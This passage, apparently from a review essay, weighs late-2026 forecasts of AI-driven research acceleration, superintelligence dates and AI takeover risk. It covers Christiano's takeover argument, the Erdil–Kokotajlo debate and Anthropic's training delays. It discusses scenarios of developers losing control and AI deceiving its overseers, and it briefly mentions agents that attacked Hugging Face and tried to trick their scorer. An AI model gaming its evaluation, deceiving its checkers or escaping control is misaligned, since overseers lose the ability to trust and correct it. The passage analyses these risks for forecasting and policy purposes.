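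The forecast of February 2027 deserves the least trust. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up means relying on rare cases that happened to get one number right, and they may get the next one wrong, especially if the model is missing something.

Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's inputs and structure, but could not firmly establish why the model had been wrong. Kokotajlo's August inputs may partly explain the error, since they implied a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by November. Even if that uplift applied to all research, Cotra's formulas would convert it to an overall speed-up of only 1.3. A speed-up of 1.7 needs an uplift of about six. The model may have started from an uplift that was much too low, or METR may have credited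 AI with progress that had another cause.

The methods give fairly similar results, but nearly all of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. If the AECI scores overstate the acceleration, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

### Christiano's argument

In 2019, Paul Christiano described people gradually losing control to automated systems. He now thinks it could happen much faster. He made the following argument in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

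1. AI does a growing share of AI research, which increases both the amount and the quality of the labour going into it.
2. Better AI researchers build better AI. This could produce a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, with a chance of about one in three if nobody slows down.
3. At some point in such rapid progress, developers will quite likely become unable to control their systems. No single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.
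4. Developers who then tried to slow down might not be able to. Their security is weak, so a rival could steal their models or methods and carry on.
5. Companies and governments might not notice in time that things were going wrong.

Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time, then a 10% risk implies that about three in ten cases of superintelligence end in takeover. The implied proportion is higher if there is a good chance that developers will slow down.

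Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that two recent events influenced the board member: OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR had published its report. Both are evidence about problems with clear answers, and they support the second step better than the third, because proving theorems gives little indication of whether an AI would want to take over or could deceive the people checking it.

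The fourth step has direct support from Christiano, who said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both companies, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix this.

### Whether his scenario needs AI beyond human level

Christiano's argument ends with AI systems "much better than humans at almost everything" that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. His one-in-three estimate is for AI capable enough to take over, so it does not show that less capable AI would fail.

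The first step requires much less ability, since an AI could do most AI research while being unable to run a shop or negotiate a lease. A system below human level in many respects could therefore start the process, like Bostrom's seed AI, which is good mainly at improving itself. The systems would take over later, after gaining the abilities they lacked. Christiano also expects people to lose control during the process, possibly before anyone has built a superintelligence.

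Overthrowing a government needs abilities that an AI wouldn't obviously learn in a data centre, such as judging which general will change sides. Christiano argues that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience, so even one trained entirely in a data centre could have abilities that people couldn't match. His argument is plausible for negotiation or hacking, where an AI can practise on simulated opponents and learn from thousands of conversations at once. It is less convincing for a coup, which gives plotters few chances to learn from failure.

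A takeover by the end of 2027 would also come long before robots could do most physical work, so the AI would have to rule through people who might refuse to obey. A superintelligence might be able to persuade them, but a weaker AI would find it much harder.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more sceptical. He and Kokotajlo compared their views in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November.

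They disagree mainly about the software intelligence explosion. Erdil gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, because there isn't enough evidence that AI can keep improving itself many times over with a fixed number of chips and little new real-world data. In effect, Erdil doubts that the returns parameter *r* will stay above 1 for long enough. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

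Kokotajlo thinks the chance is above 50%. He thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects progress to accelerate a lot after that. Today's models need far more data than people do to learn a skill, but he thinks faster research would soon remove this and other weaknesses. Unless governments or companies slow development substantially, he expects misaligned AI to be in charge within a couple of years, though he does not expect everyone to be dead by then.

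Patel summarised the difference as whether AI has a 20% chance, as Erdil thought, or a more than 50% chance of becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029. Both thought society needed a realistic plan either way. A one-in-five chance within about two years would be alarming for most other dangers, so Erdil's scepticism is of limited comfort.

Their predictions for 2027 should help show who is right. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. If 2027 ends with good laundry robots and human researchers still directing most of the work at Anthropic, that will be strong evidence for Erdil's view.

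The debate also included whether misalignment will slow the process. If an automated researcher tried to trick its scorer, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, its developers couldn't trust its results and would have to spend time checking them.

### Objections to recursive self-improvement

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and answered critics of this view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which then builds still better AI.

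A reader wrote that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace a video editor. However, AI can be good at AI research without being good at ordinary jobs. Patel expects it to become good enough at research to make as much progress in a single year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and to gain the other abilities as a result.

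Cindy Wu argued that AI improves quickly at whatever developers can measure, but that much of the difficulty lies in choosing a measure the AI can't cheat and collecting the data to train on. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters a new video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods developed for one measure have also helped with others. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, for example, but it also works for images.

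Patel cited an experiment with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in the first phase of training than better designs did. But most of the gains came from filtering data and generating artificial data, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields.

That answers the worry that labs will need doctors and lawyers for every advance, at least in the first phase of training. It doesn't fully answer Wu, because METR's November tests suggest that current models are weak at designing good measures. If models don't improve at this, people will have to keep setting the goals, and research will go no faster than they can choose what to measure.

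Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. One possibility is that gains on well-specified tasks do little for the messier work that customers pay for, which would support Erdil's view. Another is that customers are still using public models while Anthropic's researchers use better ones, in which case revenue would lag behind the models' ability.

### Forecasts for different milestones

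Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts that sound alike often refer to different events. A date might mark when AI gains a new ability, when it takes over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, or when a visible takeover happens.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027 but probably won't. These dates are uncertain partly because a small error in estimating how fast progress is accelerating can change them a lot. Mowshowitz also thinks some people overreacted to METR's report after ignoring similar statements from the labs for months.

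Google DeepMind's leaders use definitions closer to human ability. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 25 November 2026) reports that Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the company's founder, expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which few people could do.

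| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI before 2028 | 65% |
| Hassabis | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Likely |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year | About 33% |
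| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |

Lifland and colleagues' earliest estimate for AI that matches top experts in virtually every field is the same as Legg's estimate for AI that matches a typical person. Legg expects the step from typical human ability to full AGI to take several more years, while Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to close the gap in months. Their main disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will improve after it reaches roughly human level.

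Only one row is about takeover. The superintelligence dates are the earliest possible dates for an AI takeover of a state only if that requires superintelligence. If less capable AI is enough, the danger would begin sooner, and none of these forecasts gives a date for that.

### What a deliberate delay would change

Most of these forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development on purpose. Christiano's 10% is an exception, since he gave a higher figure for developers going ahead at full speed.

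Anthropic has begun to slow down slightly. In September its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start the main training of its next model at least six weeks late, in January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

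Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project modelled this six-week delay to a large training run and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and its researchers can use what they learn when training starts.

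Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model, where a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

These waits have more effect than the training delay because they apply to every new model. The effect is still small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that Claude would need six more generations to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to the critical level of ability. Six waits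 would then add only 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each one.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't lead China by that much, so Lifland wants an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most capable AI first.

Even the 60-day wait would give labs only about four extra months. Christiano estimates that they need months, possibly six to 12, just to make their models and methods hard to steal.
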